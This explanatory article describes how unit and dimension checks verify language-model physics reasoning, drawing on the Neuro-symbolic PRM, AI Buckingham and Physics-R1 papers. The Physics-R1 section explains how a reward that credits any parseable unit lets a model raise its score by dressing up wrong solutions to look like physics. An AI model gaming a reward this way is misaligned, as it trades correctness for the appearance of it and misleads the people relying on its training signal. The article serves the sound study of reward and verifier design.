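Word problems in physics usually state their units, which makes labelling easier than in code. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026) use these units to check a language model's reasoning one step at a time. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first extracts the known variables from the question, with their values and units. The model that solves the problem must then write each step in a fixed format, giving the operation, its inputs and the result with its unit.

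An ordinary program recalculates the step and accepts it only if the number agrees to within one part in 100,000 and the unit matches. The program compares units with Pint, a Python library that treats equivalent units, such as the joule and kg·m²/s², as the same. Unlike the Trail of Bits plugin, it uses no language model for the comparison.

Zi and colleagues state that this "does not strictly guarantee scientific correctness". Suppose a 2 kg cart slows from 5 m/s to 3 m/s and the question asks for its final momentum, which is 6 kg·m/s. If the model multiplies the mass by the initial speed instead, it gets 10 kg·m/s. The program also gets 10, in the right unit, and accepts the step.

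To deal with such errors, Zi and colleagues trained a second model to judge whether a step makes sense in context. They used 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 wrong ones constructed to pass the program's checks. Some of the wrong steps swap two variables with the same unit, such as initial and final velocity, and others apply a valid formula that doesn't fit the problem. The solver proposes several next steps, the program discards those that fail its checks, and the second model ranks the rest.

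The small model that reads the question is a weak point. It captured all the given information correctly in 95.2% of cases, so about one problem in 21 starts with something missing or wrong. Later steps that build on the mistake can still pass.

The program's checks improved the results, but the experiments switched the arithmetic, format and unit checks on or off together, so they don't show how much the unit checks contributed. On a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, adding the checks to the second model raised the average score from 68.8% to 74.2%. On science problems, the checks added 3.6 percentage points.

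Zi and colleagues also compared the whole system with a model that writes ordinary Python, on 100 mathematics problems that need more than four steps. The Python ran without an error but gave a wrong answer in 21% of cases, compared with 5% for their system. They credit "dimensional and structural constraints" for the difference, but competition mathematics rarely involves physical units, so the other checks and the second model probably account for most of it.

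### Comparing guessed dimensions with a reference list

A checker can also compare a model's labels with an outside source. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) describes a system that searches experimental data for dimensionless combinations of variables, such as the Reynolds number, which engineers use to compare flows of different sizes and speeds. The system needs the dimension of every variable before it can build these combinations, so an early mistake affects everything that follows.

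A language model reads the problem description and a preview of the data, and guesses each column's meaning and SI dimensions. The system then retrieves definitions from a list of 247 physical quantities and compares their dimensions with the guesses. If they conflict, the model has to revise its guess.

The search for a definition uses the column's name, the model's interpretation of it and the context, but sensibly leaves out the guessed exponents, which would bias it towards definitions that agree with the guess. The search can therefore catch errors where the model correctly labels a column as viscosity but gives viscosity the wrong dimension.

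It is less likely to catch a wrong interpretation, because the interpretation is part of the search. One test problem concerns a conducting fluid in a magnetic field and uses μ for the fluid's viscosity. In electromagnetism, μ is the usual symbol for magnetic permeability. If the model took μ for permeability, the search could return the definition of permeability, which would match the guessed dimension. The problem description prevents this by naming μ as the dynamic viscosity, but many real data files have only the symbol.

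The definitions aren't fully independent of language models either. Cheng and colleagues compiled them with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which searched for and cross-checked references on SI units and specialist literature. Each entry lists its sources, so a person can verify it once and reuse it for every problem, which takes far less work than checking new labels in every project.

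### A reward for units that parse

Unit checks can also be part of a model's training. In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) trained a model on physics problems by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Yang compared a simple reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a detailed reward that also gives credit for other features. One of these, worth 0.15, is meant to encourage consistent dimensions.

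The program looks for numbers followed by units and awards the 0.15 if it finds at least one unit and SymPy, a Python library for algebra, recognises them all. It doesn't check whether they are the right units. A solution that gives a force in kilograms or adds metres to seconds gets the same 0.15 as a correct one.

Yang illustrates the effect with eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. Units affect the reward only among the four wrong attempts, because the four correct ones all get the maximum reward of 1. The last two columns show how strongly training pushes the model away from each attempt, measured in standard deviations from the average reward. The detailed column is recalculated from the rewards because Yang's printed values don't follow from them.

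| Wrong attempt | For units | Total detailed reward | Push, detailed reward | Push, simple reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1 |
| 19.8, with units | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.96 | −1 |
| 42.0, with a fraction | 0 | 0.30 | −0.83 | −1 |
| No final answer | 0 | 0 | −1.59 | −1 |

The detailed reward discourages the near miss of 19.8 about twice as strongly as it discourages the answer of 42.0 with units and a fraction. When the model can't solve a problem, it can therefore increase its reward by making its wrong solution look more like physics.

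After the same amount of training, the model trained with the simple reward scored 4.9 to 8.9 percentage points higher on three of four benchmarks with open-ended questions. On the fourth, the detailed reward led by 0.7 points, which Yang counts as a tie. The comparison used one training run for each reward. It also doesn't show how much the unit term hurt performance, because the detailed reward also rewarded formatting and algebra separately and penalized violations of conservation laws. Yang recommends the simple reward and keeps the detailed one only for comparison.

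The simple reward doesn't appear to check units either. When the reference answer is a number, the program accepts anything within 1% of it and, if necessary, reads only the number at the start of the model's answer. If the correct answer were 19.6 N, the program would probably accept "19.6 kg" and reject "0.0196 kN", which is the same force. To reward matching units, the program would have to compare the model's unit with the one in the answer key, which Pint could do.
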